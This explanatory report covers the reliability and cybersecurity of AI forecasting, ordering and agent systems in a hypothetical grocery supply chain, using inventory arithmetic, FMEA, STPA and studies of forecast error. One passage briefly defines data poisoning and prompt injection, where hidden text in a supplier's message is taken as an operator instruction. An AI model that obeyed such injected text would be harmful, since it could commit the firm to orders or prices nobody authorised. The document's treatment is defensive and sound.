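# Reliability and cybersecurity of AI systems in supply chains

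## Where AI sits in a supply chain and what can go wrong

A supply chain is the sequence of sites and firms through which goods move from factory to customer. Software engineers also use the term for the code and models that a firm obtains from others, but "bought-in models and software" is a clearer name for those. Artificial intelligence (AI) in a supply chain usually means machine-learning software that forecasts demand, orders stock, routes goods or runs warehouse equipment. Machine learning derives its rules from past data instead of taking them from a programmer. McDaniel (2026) reported in *The Messy Reality of Supply Chain Automation* that the executives he met at two industry conferences all agreed that AI had been part of their processes for at least a decade. Language-model agents are newer. These programs read and write text and can also operate other software, for instance to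 place an order or answer a supplier.

Reliability and cybersecurity both matter to a firm that depends on AI systems. Reliability is the degree to which a system keeps giving usable outputs under ordinary conditions, including conditions that have changed since it was built. Cybersecurity is the degree to which it withstands people who try to make it fail or use it for their own ends. A firm needs evidence on both before it can write an assurance case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting.

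### One product from till to factory

A hypothetical grocery chain has four stages: a store, a regional depot, a national distribution centre and a factory. A stage, or "echelon" in the operations literature, is one site or firm that receives orders from below and places orders above. Daily demand for one of the chain's 20,000 products is normally distributed, with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20. Each day's demand is independent of the last, and falls between 80 and 120 units on about two days in three.

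The till records each sale, and a forecasting model uses these records to estimate what customers will want over the coming days. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit past data. Forecast error is the difference between the estimate and what customers actually want. Some error is unavoidable. Even a model that had learned this product's demand perfectly, and so forecast 100 units every day, would have errors with a standard deviation of 20. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory firm, predicted that 70% of large organisations will use AI-based forecasting by 2030, and described the aim as "touchless" forecasting, without frequent manual inputs or regular human intervention.

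A replenishment model converts the forecast into an order to the depot, allowing for the lead time, which is the delay between placing an order and receiving the goods. If stores together want more than the depot holds, an allocation model divides the stock among them. Routing models then choose the lorry's path and estimate its arrival time. The consultancy PwC India described agents that recalculate routes as capacity and demand change, in a report covered by Express Computer in *Why most enterprise AI supply chain bets still aren't paying off*. Arrival estimates also affect ordering, since a store expecting a late delivery needs more stock to last until it arrives.

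At the national centre, robots pick, pack and sort goods. They are part of operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as conveyors and refrigeration, so a mistake can damage goods or injure someone as well as disrupt a plan. Much of the communication between the centre and the factory is text, such as price offers, delivery notices and apologies for delay, and language models now read and write some of it. PwC India's account of procurement describes the most extensive use, in which agents gather purchase requests, negotiate with suppliers against a set price baseline and draft the contracts.

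### How much the store should order

The store orders once a day and waits four days for delivery, as do the stages above it. An order placed on Monday arrives on Friday, and Tuesday's order arrives on Saturday, so on Monday the store has to plan for five days of demand. Those five days are the protection interval, which is the delivery time plus the time between orders.

A common ordering rule sets an order-up-to level, a target for stock on hand plus stock on order, less unfilled orders. Each order restores the total to that target. To find the level, the store first needs expected demand over the protection interval, which is 5 × 100 = 500 units. It then needs a margin for bad luck. Because the days are independent, their variances add: 5 × 20² = 2,000, and the square root gives a standard deviation of about 44.7 units over five days (the same as 20 × √5). The store wants a service level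 of 95%, meaning a 95% chance that stock covers demand over one protection interval. In a normal distribution, 95% of outcomes lie below the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations. Hence:

order-up-to level = 5 × 100 + 1.645 × 20 × √5 ≈ 574 units

About 74 of these units are safety stock, held only in case demand is higher than expected. Suppose one evening the store has 170 units on hand, 300 on order and no unfilled orders. The total is 470, so the store orders 104 more.

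While the target stays at 574, each order replaces what customers took since the previous one. Every unit added to the daily forecast raises the target by five, so a model that raises its forecast from 100 to 110 adds 50 units to a single order. Such jumps are one source of the bullwhip effect, in which orders vary more at each stage further from the customer. This simple example can be checked by hand, but real demand also varies with weekends, promotions and weather, and a real firm would not assume a normal distribution for a product that sells twice a week.

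### Models that advise and models that act

*Warehouses Moving to Operational Deployment of AI*, published by MHL News, reports that Gartner's analysts sort warehouse AI into four kinds: conventional optimisation models for forecasting, labour, routes and stock; generative AI that writes work instructions and procedures; agents that recommend or partly carry out multi-step tasks; and robots. For safety, whether a person has to approve an output before it takes effect matters at least as much as the kind of technology.

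| Component | When it advises | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Demand forecasting | A planner sees the forecast and can change it | The forecast goes straight into the order calculation |
| Replenishment | A buyer approves a proposed order | The system sends the order |
| Allocation | A planner reviews the proposed split | The system reserves stock for each store |
| Routing and arrival times | A dispatcher picks from suggested routes | The system redirects the lorry |
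| Warehouse equipment | A screen directs a worker to a shelf | A robot moves the goods |
| Supplier messages | A buyer edits and sends a draft | An agent replies and commits the firm to a price or date |

AI in a supply chain can give advice or act on its own decisions. GENESIS, a simulator built by MIT's Center for Transportation & Logistics and the warehouse-systems vendor Mecalux, compares thousands of scenarios and recommends how much stock each warehouse should hold and when to replenish it (MIT CTL, 2026). An ordering agent, by contrast, is a language model that decides order quantities and can place the orders itself.

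The same model can fall on either side, depending on how the firm connects it. A forecasting model doesn't place orders, but if its forecast enters the order formula without anyone reviewing it, the forecast determines the order. People can also approve orders without really checking them. A buyer who spent five seconds on each of the store's 20,000 daily order lines would need almost 28 hours to get through them. *When AI Breaks the Supply Chain* (National Law Review, 2026) similarly argues that when retailers' systems make hundreds of thousands of decisions a day, more fine-grained decisions leave less chance of catching an error of judgement before it does damage.

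### How far firms let them act

In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), a nationally representative survey, between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. Among retailers, the share was around 14%, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. Counting firms understates AI's reach because large firms adopt it more often. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. These figures cover all types of AI and don't separately count models that order or move goods.

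Surveys give very different figures for how widely supply chains use AI. MIT's logistics laboratory and Mecalux surveyed nearly 2,000 experienced warehouse and supply chain professionals in 21 countries, and 56% reported agentic AI at large-scale deployment or full integration, according to MHL News in *AI Will Make 25% of Warehouse Decisions for 50% of Companies*. inFlow Inventory's *81% of Inventory Operators Want AI. Only 11% Are Using It* (2026) surveyed 400 operations professionals and found that only 11% used any AI tool in their daily work, while 85% relied on spreadsheets as a primary inventory tool. Both surveys involve a company that sells warehouse or inventory systems, and they probably reached very different people. *Reinventing Supply Chains with Human-Agent Operations*, also from MHL News, reports a survey of 1,000 senior executives by the consultancy Capgemini, in which 22%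 of organisations had piloted or implemented AI agents, up from 16% in 2025. Capgemini's figure is far below 56% even though it includes pilots, so the MIT and Mecalux respondents seem either unusually advanced or unusually likely to overstate their progress.

Gartner's findings support the more cautious reading. Its November 2025 survey of 140 senior supply chain leaders found that 83% were either applying AI to specific uses one at a time or scaling it gradually, according to IT-Online's *AI is not driving supply chain operating model transformation* (2026). Caleb Thomson, an analyst quoted in Gartner's release (2026), saw few organisations that had truly built AI into their core operations, even among those with proven gains.

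Some of the largest companies are exceptions. In *The agentic supply chain*, Deloitte reported that the freight company C.H. Robinson had more than 30 agents that processed over three million shipment tasks in 2025, and described autonomous agents at Walmart in inventory management, supplier negotiation and logistics. Deloitte advises companies on such projects, and the task count doesn't show how many tasks took effect without human approval.

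The MIT and Mecalux survey is the most informative source on how much authority AI agents have, even if its adoption figures run high. Agents decided on inventory movements without human approval in 51% of the agentic uses that respondents described, and on data corrections in 42%. Only 22% of those uses allowed an agent to make commitments to customers, and 12% allowed financial decisions. MHL News reported that the AI usually works within defined limits while employees watch and can step in. Engineers call such a limit a guardrail when it is a fixed rule outside the model that blocks or restricts the model's actions.

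An agent's power to correct data may call for some caution, though firms seem to regard it as minor. In the worked example, if an agent wrongly "corrects" the store's stock record from 170 units to 70, the next order rises by 100 units, even though the agent has no authority to buy anything.

Forecasts for the next few years also conflict. In the MIT and Mecalux survey, 57% of companies expected AI to make more than a quarter of day-to-day warehouse decisions on its own by 2028. *Supply chain autonomous planning will see gradual growth* (Gibson, 2026) reported a much lower forecast from Gartner for planning. By 2030, only 5% of the organisations that automate some of their planning will make at least 10% of their planning decisions autonomously. The forecasts differ partly because moving a pallet is a smaller decision than setting a stock policy. But Gartner also predicted that AI will resolve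 60% of supply chain disruptions without human intervention by 2031, which is hard to reconcile with the 5% unless most disruptions are small. *AI to Resolve 60% of Supply Chain Disruptions Without Humans* (MHL News) reported that Gartner advised firms to restrict full automation to low-risk decisions for now. Executives may be becoming more cautious too, as the share who told Capgemini that they expected fully automated supply chains within three to five years fell from 37% in 2025 to 25%.

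### Faults, attacks and outages

A fault is a defect or mismatch that makes a system behave wrongly without anyone intending it. The store's forecasting model may have been trained on data from years when the store had no nearby competitor. When a rival opens across the road, the model keeps forecasting 100 units a day although customers now want 80. This is distribution shift, a change in the world after training that makes a model's training data a poor guide to current conditions.

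An attack is deliberate. Someone might alter the sales records used to train the model so that its later outputs serve the attacker (data poisoning), or hide text in a supplier's message that a language model treats as an instruction from its operator (prompt injection). In an outage, the system is unavailable, for example because the company that hosts the forecasting service has gone offline. If many grocers rent the same service, they all lose it at once (a common-cause failure).

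The categories overlap because a fault or an attack can cause an outage. For example, a programming mistake can take the ordering system down, and so can a criminal who encrypts its files for ransom.

Two more terms from security engineering help to separate these cases. Integrity means that data, models and instructions remain as authorised people left them, so data poisoning is a loss of integrity. Availability means that a system works when people need it, so an outage is a loss of availability. The forecast that misses the new competitor involves neither kind of loss. Nobody has tampered with the data and the model runs as its makers intended, but the store still orders the wrong amount. A check that files are unaltered will therefore miss an outdated model, and a test of forecast accuracy on last year's sales can miss an attack that left those sales records unchanged.

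### Why a wrong forecast is hard to notice

A wrong forecast is harder to notice than an outage because it still arrives on time and in the right format. When the ordering system is off, the depot notices that no orders are arriving, and staff start telephoning. TechTarget's *AI didn't break enterprise systems -- it exposed them* describes the same problem with bad inputs, saying that machine learning does not slow down when its data are wrong but keeps producing confident recommendations.

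Suppose the model forecasts 90 units a day when true demand is still 100. The order-up-to level falls by 50, to about 524, which is 24 units, or 0.53 standard deviations, above expected demand over five days. This 10% forecast error raises the risk of running short in any interval from 5% to about 30%, and the shelves look normal the rest of the time.

A miss of 10 units is hard to spot in the daily figures because it is half of one standard deviation, and even a perfect forecast would often miss by that much. Averaging the errors over *n* days reduces the standard deviation of the random part to 20/√*n*, so a steady bias of 10 units equals two standard deviations only after 16 days. An alarm at that threshold would also go off by chance for about 900 of the 20,000 products if every forecast were sound. Forecasts that are too high are even harder to notice, since a forecast of 110 leaves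 no shelf empty and adds about 50 units of stock, which someone may later mark down or throw away.

Sales records can hide a forecast that was too low. If 100 customers want a product and the store has only 85 units, the till records 85 sales. Unless the firm marks that day as a stockout, the model is retrained with 85 as the true demand, and the forecast falls further.

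## Mapping the automated decisions and what they depend on

Before a firm can test its automated decisions, it needs a list of them. The list should cover every point at which software changes an order, a stock record, a route, a price or the movement of a machine, including decisions that a person approves only as a formality. It helps to work backwards from effects. Whoever compiles the list can take an order that the depot received yesterday, find the system that sent it, and then find where that system got each number. For every decision, the firm records:

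1. the inputs, and where each one comes from;
2. the action that the output triggers, and whether someone must approve it first;
3. who can stop the action, during which hours and by what means;
4. how soon an error would show, and to whom;
5. the data feeds, vendors and cloud services that the decision shares with others.

For the grocery chain, part of the map might look like this:

| Decision | Inputs | Action | Who can stop it | When an error would show | Shared dependencies |
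|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand forecast | Till sales, promotions, weather | Sets a new order-up-to level | Forecasting team, office hours | Weeks later, if small | Till feed, cloud host |
| Store order | Forecast, stock record, delivery time | Sends an order to the depot at 8 p.m. | Buyer, until 10 p.m. | At least four days later | Till feed, cloud host |
| Depot allocation | Store orders, depot stock | Reserves stock for each store | Depot planner | At the next delivery | Cloud host |
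| Reply to a supplier | Emails, price baseline | Commits the firm to a price or date | Buyer, if the agent asks | When the invoice arrives | Language-model vendor |

The third and fourth items need honest answers. If the buyer goes home at six, nobody can stop an order that leaves at eight. An order takes four days to arrive, so a wrong quantity can't show on the shelf before then. By that time the model has placed at least three more orders on the same basis. The last column shows where one fault could spoil several decisions at once. In this example, three of the four decisions depend on the cloud host.

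### Starting from components: failure modes and effects analysis

In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst works out how each component could fail and how that failure would affect the whole system. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) sets out the steps for machine-learning systems. The analyst lists what each component has to do, the ways it could go wrong, the effects and causes of each failure, and the controls that would detect it. The analyst then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and detection, and multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number. The failures with the highest numbers get attention first.

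*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) offers a short list of causes to check when a model's prediction is wrong: a hardware failure, an unstable model or an improper input. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, add causes specific to language-model agents, such as ambiguous instructions, excess permissions and actions that nobody can reverse. Applied to the components around the store's replenishment model, with invented scores, the method gives:

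| Component and failure | Effect on the store | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting model runs 10% low after demand changes | Target falls by 50 units, so the store runs short more often | 5 | 6 | 9 | 270 |
| Delivery-time setting stays at four days when deliveries take six | Target covers five days of demand instead of seven, so the store nearly always runs short | 8 | 3 | 3 | 72 |
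| Till feed sends one day's sales twice | Stock record falls 100 units too far; next order is 100 units too large | 4 | 3 | 4 | 48 |
| Forecasting service goes offline | Store sends no order that day | 7 | 3 | 1 | 21 |

The direction of the detection score is easy to get wrong. Rismani and colleagues and Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, both describe a scale on which a high score means that detection is likely. Multiplying by that score ranks failures higher when they are easier to detect. In the table, it would put the offline service first with 210 and the quiet forecast error last with 60. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* avoids the problem by scoring "lack of detectability".

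Even with the scale the right way round, the scores are judgements. They are also ranks, so a score of 270 doesn't mean nearly four times the risk of 72. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reviews attempts to replace these judgements with machine learning, including one that predicts risk priority numbers in food supply chains. A model trained on past failures would probably help least with kinds of failure that haven't happened before.

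### Starting from control actions: STPA

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from control actions, the commands by which one part of a system directs another. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) argues that accidents can come from interactions between parts that have not failed. In one of its examples, from Washington state, a rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device and the car ferries both worked as intended, but the ferries' motion triggered the device in parked rental cars, and the disabled cars blocked the ferries until tow trucks came.

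The method has four steps, and the first is to name the losses and hazards. A loss is anything stakeholders find unacceptable, including lost sales and wasted food as well as injury. A hazard is a system state that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. For the store, one hazard is holding too little stock to meet demand, and another is holding more than it can sell before the stock expires.

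Next, the analyst draws the control structure, which shows who or what directs each part and what information comes back. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) explains that a controller can be an algorithm, a person or an organisation. The replenishment model controls the store's stock by sending orders to the depot, and it receives sales records, stock counts and delivery notices. Leveson and Thomas call the controller's picture of the world its process model, which here consists of 170 units on hand, 300 on order and a delivery time of four days.

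The third step is to ask how each control action could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways, which for the store's orders could look like this:

- The model sends no order when stock on hand and on order is too low.
- The model orders far more than the store can sell before the stock expires.
- The order reaches the depot after the evening cut-off.
- A promotional increase in the order-up-to level stays in force after the promotion has ended. (This kind applies only to actions that last for some time.)

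Finally, the analyst looks for scenarios that would produce each unsafe action. Suppose the depot cancels any part of an order that it can't fill that day, while the store's model counts those units as on order until they arrive. If the depot cancels 100 units without notice, the model keeps counting them, and the store's effective target drops from 574 to 474, below the 500 units that it expects to sell over five days. The risk of running short rises from 5% to about 72% and stays there until someone clears the old order, even though the forecast and arithmetic are sound and the depot followed its own rule.

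An FMEA of the individual components could easily miss this, since none of them has failed. Pan and colleagues extend FMEA to the interfaces between components, which would improve the chances of finding it. In STPA, the finding is then inverted into a requirement that the model must not count units as on order once the depot has cancelled them. The depot therefore has to send cancellation notices, and a tester can check that the model acts on them.

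For security, the analyst also asks whether an attacker could cause each scenario. For example, someone who can block the depot's cancellation notices can create the same shortage on purpose.

### Choosing between the methods

Slides published by INCOSE, a systems engineering association, match FMEA to systems that are unreliable but not unsafe, and STPA to systems that are unsafe but not unreliable. By that division, FMEA fits the offline forecasting service and STPA fits the cancelled order. FMEA suits data feeds, servers and equipment, where the firm knows the parts and can estimate how often they fail. STPA is better suited to decisions that pass between software, staff and other firms.

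According to Leveson and Thomas, STPA has found everything that older methods found in every comparison, and more besides, at much lower cost. Leveson created the method, and two published comparisons are less favourable. Sulaman and colleagues applied both methods to a car's collision-avoidance system, where STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA 21. In their row-by-row comparison, 11 of the STPA hazards had no FMEA counterpart, and eight of the FMEA hazards had no STPA counterpart. (Their summary chart gives nine instead of 11.)

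Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students analyse three systems, including train doors and anti-lock brakes. On average, STPA found 44% of the software safety requirements identified by any method, while FMEA found 33%. STPA took 116 minutes and FMEA took 94, but sessions lasted only two hours, so some STPA groups may have run out of time. The sample was also very small because the students worked in three groups. Neither comparison involved a forecasting model, but together they suggest that each method finds things the other misses.

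Using both FMEA and STPA on everything would take a lot of work. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners and found that both methods offered useful structure but were hard to fit into the fast pace of machine-learning work. A reasonable compromise is to run FMEA on every shared component in the map and use STPA only for decisions that take effect without approval.

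### Ranking by exposure

Neither method shows how much money is at stake. STPA has no ranking step at all, as Sulaman and colleagues point out, and a risk priority number has no unit. A simple estimate of exposure fills the gap:

exposure = products affected × daily loss per product × days until noticed

In one hypothetical case, a bad forecast for a single product costs £50 a day, and an alarm on forecast errors takes 29 days to go off. In another, a fault in a shared data feed costs £5 a day for each of the 20,000 products, and staff notice after two days.

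- Single product: 1 × £50 × 29 = £1,450
- Shared feed: 20,000 × £5 × 2 = £200,000

The feed's exposure is about 138 times as large, even though it costs each product a tenth as much per day and staff notice it far sooner. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic and do not measure actual losses from shared vendors.

Exposure measures the size of one event, not how often it happens. If one product in a hundred suffers the smaller error each year, the chain loses 200 × £1,450 = £290,000 a year. A feed failure every five years averages only £40,000 a year. These annual averages help the firm decide where to spend on prevention, but they can hide a loss large enough to hurt it in a single week. Pan and colleagues warn that failures of AI agents often follow this pattern, with most harmless and a few catastrophic. The firm should therefore use the exposure ranking to decide what to test and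 limit first.

### Setting a tolerable loss

A tolerable loss is the most the firm is willing to lose from one event, or in one year, before it has to change the system. Ciceri, Caniato and Moretto, in *Integrating artificial intelligence capabilities in supply chain cyber risk management*, describe risk treatment as keeping a company's overall risk within acceptable limits. The people who answer for the consequences, such as the finance director and the head of stores, should choose those limits, rather than the team that built the model. They should do so before testing, because once the results are in, it is tempting to set the limit just above the losses the system produced.

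Suppose they set a limit of £50,000 per event. The faulty feed costs £100,000 a day, so staff would have to notice it within half a day. If they need at least two days, the firm could divide the feed so that no fault reaches more than 5,000 products (5,000 products × £5 a day × 2 days = £50,000). The single-product error would take 1,000 days to reach the same limit, so a 29-day alarm is good enough for it. The firm would still need an annual limit in case 200 products go wrong separately.

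Some losses, such as injuries from a warehouse robot or food made unsafe by a refrigeration fault, don't belong in this calculation. Each of these risks needs its own limit, which savings elsewhere can't offset.

### How maps go wrong

A map that stops at the firm's direct suppliers will miss shared dependencies further back. For example, the forecasting and routing vendors may look independent but rent from the same cloud host. Ciceri and colleagues note that attackers can reach a firm through its second-, third- or fourth-tier suppliers. The grocery chain should ask each vendor which hosts, data sources and models it relies on. A bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what a product contains, can supply part of the answer.

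Shared models deserve particular attention because agents built on the same model often failed together in experiments cited by Pan and colleagues. If two agents each miss one bad order in 100 and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same bad order only once in 10,000, but if they always miss the same orders, the second agent adds no protection.

Maps also often leave out spreadsheets, which most of the operations professionals in inFlow Inventory's survey relied on. A buyer might keep expected promotional sales in a personal file and upload it every Friday. The file affects thousands of orders, but it has no owner on the map and nobody else knows how to correct it. Interviewing buyers and searching for manual uploads is more likely to uncover such files than checking a diagram from the IT department.

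Vendor updates can make the map out of date. Suppose that after an update, the stock system reports cases of 12 instead of single units. The store's 170 units now appear as 14, and the next order rises from 104 units to 260. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence of reliability applies only to the exact configuration tested and stops being valid when the model, its data or its tools change. Each row of the map therefore needs a version number and a date, and contracts should require vendors to announce changes early enough for the firm to retest the affected decisions.

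## Testing forecasting and ordering models for ordinary failure

Most failures of forecasting and ordering models happen without an attacker. The stock record may be wrong, demand may have changed since training, or the sales history may leave out customers who found an empty shelf. A firm may also have trained its model for accuracy when it wanted lower costs. In the grocery chain, all of these faults lead to a wrong order, usually because the order-up-to level is effectively too high or too low. Someone who deliberately alters sales data can cause similar errors, but detecting tampering takes different tests.

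### What a small bias costs

A biased forecast misses in the same direction day after day. For the grocery store, a forecast that is 10% too low reduces the order-up-to level from 574 units to about 524 and the service level from 95% to about 70%.

Random errors do less harm than a consistent bias because they partly cancel out. Over five days, random variation of 20 units a day adds up to 44.7 units, while a bias of 10 units a day adds up to 50.

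| Daily forecast | Order-up-to level | Service level |
|---|---|---|
| 80 (20% low) | 474 | 28% |
| 90 (10% low) | 524 | 70% |
| 95 (5% low) | 549 | 86% |
| 100 (correct) | 574 | 95% |
| 110 (10% high) | 624 | 99.7% |

Common accuracy measures barely reflect this. Mean absolute error, the average size of the misses regardless of direction, is 16.0 units for the correct forecast of 100 and 17.9 for the biased forecast of 90. The biased forecast's error is 12% higher, but its risk of running short is six times as high. A firm should therefore also track the average signed error, which would show the bias directly.

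### Stock records that don't match the shelf

A replenishment model works from stock records, which often don't match what is on the shelf. *Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (DeHoratius and Raman, 2008) examined nearly 370,000 records from 37 stores of one retailer and found that 65% were wrong. The average error was five units, or 35% of the stock on the shelf, according to *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing* (Rekik, Oliva and colleagues, 2025). The 2025 study covered about 24,000 products in 11 British grocery stores and also found wrong records for about 65% of the products. The median error was four units where the record was too low and three where it was too high. Theft, spoilage, scanning mistakes and misplaced goods all contribute to these errors.

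A stock record that is too low leads to unnecessary orders, and one that is too high delays necessary ones. The damage depends on how fast the product sells. For the product that sells 100 units a day, a record three units too high lowers the effective target from 574 to 571 and the service level from 95% to about 94%. For a slow product with a target of three units, the same error can stop sales. The shelf is empty but the record shows three units, so the system orders nothing, and without sales the record never falls. Researchers call this inventory freezing, and it lasts until someone counts the stock. DeHoratius and Raman estimated by simulation that it costs about 1% of sales, which they regarded as a lower bound.

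Correcting the records may be worth more than that. Rekik and colleagues found that store-wide sales rose by about 11% in the two months after a full count, and all of the gain came from products whose recorded stock had been too high. That figure comes from a single matched pair of stores. In an earlier project with seven large European retailers, Rekik and Syntetos found gains of 4% to 8%, which is probably a more reliable estimate.

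Staff can test inventory records by counting a random sample of products and comparing the counts with the records. DeHoratius and Raman found that 26.4% of the variation in errors lay between product categories and only 2.7% between stores, so the sample should cover every category even if it covers few stores. Between counts, staff can look for products that have unexpectedly stopped selling. One day without a sale is suspicious for a product that usually sells 100 a day, but a product that sells once every ten days on average has about a 5% chance of going 30 days without a sale even if nothing is wrong.

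A stock count shows inventory on a single day, and the corrections made after it can be wrong. Rekik and colleagues cite a 1960 study of a US government supply facility in which the correction procedures caused around 80% of the discrepancies. Firms that let agents correct stock data without approval should therefore recount some of the corrected products.

### Sales that hide demand

A till records sales, so it misses demand that the store had no stock to meet. Suppose the shelf starts each day with 90 units and nothing carries over to the next day. Demand still averages 100 and exceeds 90 on about 69% of days. The till records 90 on those days and the actual demand on the others, so recorded sales average about 86.

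If the store retrains its model on those records and stocks 86 units, recorded sales average about 83. Stocking 83 then gives about 81, because the model is learning from a shortage it helped cause. Comparing forecasts with recorded sales would mislead the firm, because a forecast of 86 looks about three units too high against sales of 83 when it is 14 units too low. Safety stock normally prevents this spiral, because a store that covers demand in 95% of intervals seldom sells out. The spiral starts once another fault has used up that stock.

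*FreshRetailNet-50K* (Wang, Gu et al., 2025) measured the problem using three months of hourly records from 898 fresh-food stores in China. The share of products out of stock rose from under 2% after the morning restocking to 26% by 8 p.m. Forecasts from a model trained on the raw sales were 7.37% too low overall and 11.46% too low for fast sellers. In the grocery store's formula, those errors would reduce the service level to about 79% and 64%, respectively.

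In the worked example, it is better to treat demand on a sold-out day as "at least 90" than to drop the day. Dropping the sold-out days makes the estimate of average demand worse, because it leaves only the days when demand was below 90, and those average about 77 units. If the analyst keeps them and knows that the standard deviation is 20, she can calculate the average from the 31% of days when stock was left over. That percentage means that 90 is half a standard deviation below the average, so the average is 100.

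Dropping periods makes more sense when recorded sales are zero because the shelf was empty the whole time, as in the VN2 Inventory Planning Challenge, a contest that scored grocery ordering by its cost. *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (Szabłowski, 2026) describes the winning entry, which treated the 10.6% of weeks marked out of stock as missing data.

With hourly records, a firm can estimate what customers would have bought after an item sold out. When Wang and colleagues did this before training, the same forecasting model's forecasts were between 0.6% and 2.8% too high overall, depending on the estimation method. For slow sellers, this step could make forecasts less accurate. They were 1.7% too low when the model was trained on raw sales, but as much as 9% too high when it was trained on the estimates. Several of the researchers work for Dingdong, the company that released the data.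 They could score the forecasts only in periods without shortages, because true demand can't be observed when items are out of stock.

A firm can test its method for estimating demand on sold-out days by hiding sales it knows about. It takes days that sold about 100 units and ended with plenty of stock, caps the recorded sales at 90, and checks whether the method's estimate is close to 100. However, days with full shelves may not resemble days that sell out. Wang and colleagues found more shortages when discounts were deep or it rained, which are also times when demand is unusual.

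### Demand that changes after training

The best-known distribution shift of recent years came in 2020, when the pandemic led shoppers to clear supermarket shelves of toilet paper and restaurants to cancel their orders within weeks. The previous few years of sales data contained nothing similar. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) compared forecasts of national output and other economic series during the pandemic. Some errors doubled, and the simplest method, which repeats the last value, fell to the bottom of the rankings.

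Chronos and Moirai performed best. Both are pretrained time-series models. They learn from large collections of data from many fields, then forecast a new series from its recent history without being trained on it. This appeals to retailers with thousands of products and little history for some of them. But Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, point out that a model trained on any data from 2020 may have learned the shape of that year's shock, and can reproduce it in series outside its training data. The two models may therefore have done well partly because they had already learned the shock in training.

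Pretrained models are not clearly better in normal times either. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) cites benchmarks in which they were competitive with, but no better than, models tuned for the task, and worse than statistical methods on irregular series. Sales of slow-selling groceries are irregular in this way. *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (2025) found that accuracy without further training depends heavily on how closely the new data resemble the training data. Good results on electricity demand are therefore weak evidence that a model will forecast yoghurt sales accurately.

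Models trained on a firm's own sales have trouble with unfamiliar products too. *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* (Iyer and Dabbeeru, 2026) compared several kinds of model on public data from four retailers. LightGBM, a popular retail forecasting model that combines many small decision trees, forecast as little as two thirds of actual sales for existing products left out of its training data. If the grocery store's forecast were that low, its target would be about 407 units against expected demand of 500, and it would run short in about 98% of intervals. Most of the loss of accuracy came from relying on product labels. LightGBM's scaled error rose by up to 0.311 on unfamiliar products when it used the labels, but by at most 0.061 when it did not. The test did not include newly launched products with no sales history, which are probably even harder to forecast.

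Firms often look for shift by measuring how far new data have moved from old data. One such measure, the Wasserstein-1 distance, is the average amount the values in one set would have to move to match those in the other. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, checked whether this distance and two similar measures could identify harmful shifts for two pretrained models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM. They tested nine shifts in road-traffic data, such as weekdays to weekends. In seven of the nine, the models did as well as before or better. The worst temporal failure, with errors up to 29% higher, came from the shift with the smallest distance in its dataset.

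The models' design explains much of this. Before forecasting, they subtract the average of the recent history and divide by its standard deviation, and they reverse both steps on the forecast. If *f*(*x*) is the forecast from a history *x*, then *f*(*ax* + *b*) = *a* *f*(*x*) + *b* for any positive *a*. If all past and future values rise by 50, the forecast also rises by 50, so the error stays the same even though the distance is 50.

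Suppose the grocery store's customers swap their Saturday and Thursday shopping. The daily sales figures are the same but in a different order, so a distance that ignores order is zero, even though the forecasts for both days are wrong. A permanent fall from 100 units to 80 would produce a large distance, but it would not harm the model's forecasts once its entire history came after the change. With the 512-step histories that Bishi and colleagues used, that would take nearly 17 months of daily sales.

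Bishi and colleagues also cite a study across different datasets in which the distance did correlate with error, with a correlation above 0.60. Distance may help identify which datasets will be hard to forecast, but it seems a poor guide to which changes within one operation will make forecasts worse. A retailer should measure forecast errors directly, split by weekday, season, promotion and length of product history.

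### When the most accurate forecast isn't the cheapest

Training minimizes a chosen measure of error, which may not match what the firm wants. The forecast with the lowest mean absolute error is the median, the value that demand exceeds half the time. If a product sells on fewer than half of all days, its median daily demand is zero, and a store that ordered on that basis would never restock it. Percentage error becomes enormous when sales are close to zero, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found it unusable on slow days for this reason.

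Shortages and surpluses also cost different amounts. The VN2 contest charged 1.0 for each unit of lost sales and 0.2 for each unit left at the end of the week. In a single period with those costs, the cheapest stock level has a 1.0 ÷ (1.0 + 0.2), or about 83%, chance of covering demand. By the same formula, the grocery store's 95% service level makes sense if a missing unit costs 19 times as much as a leftover one.

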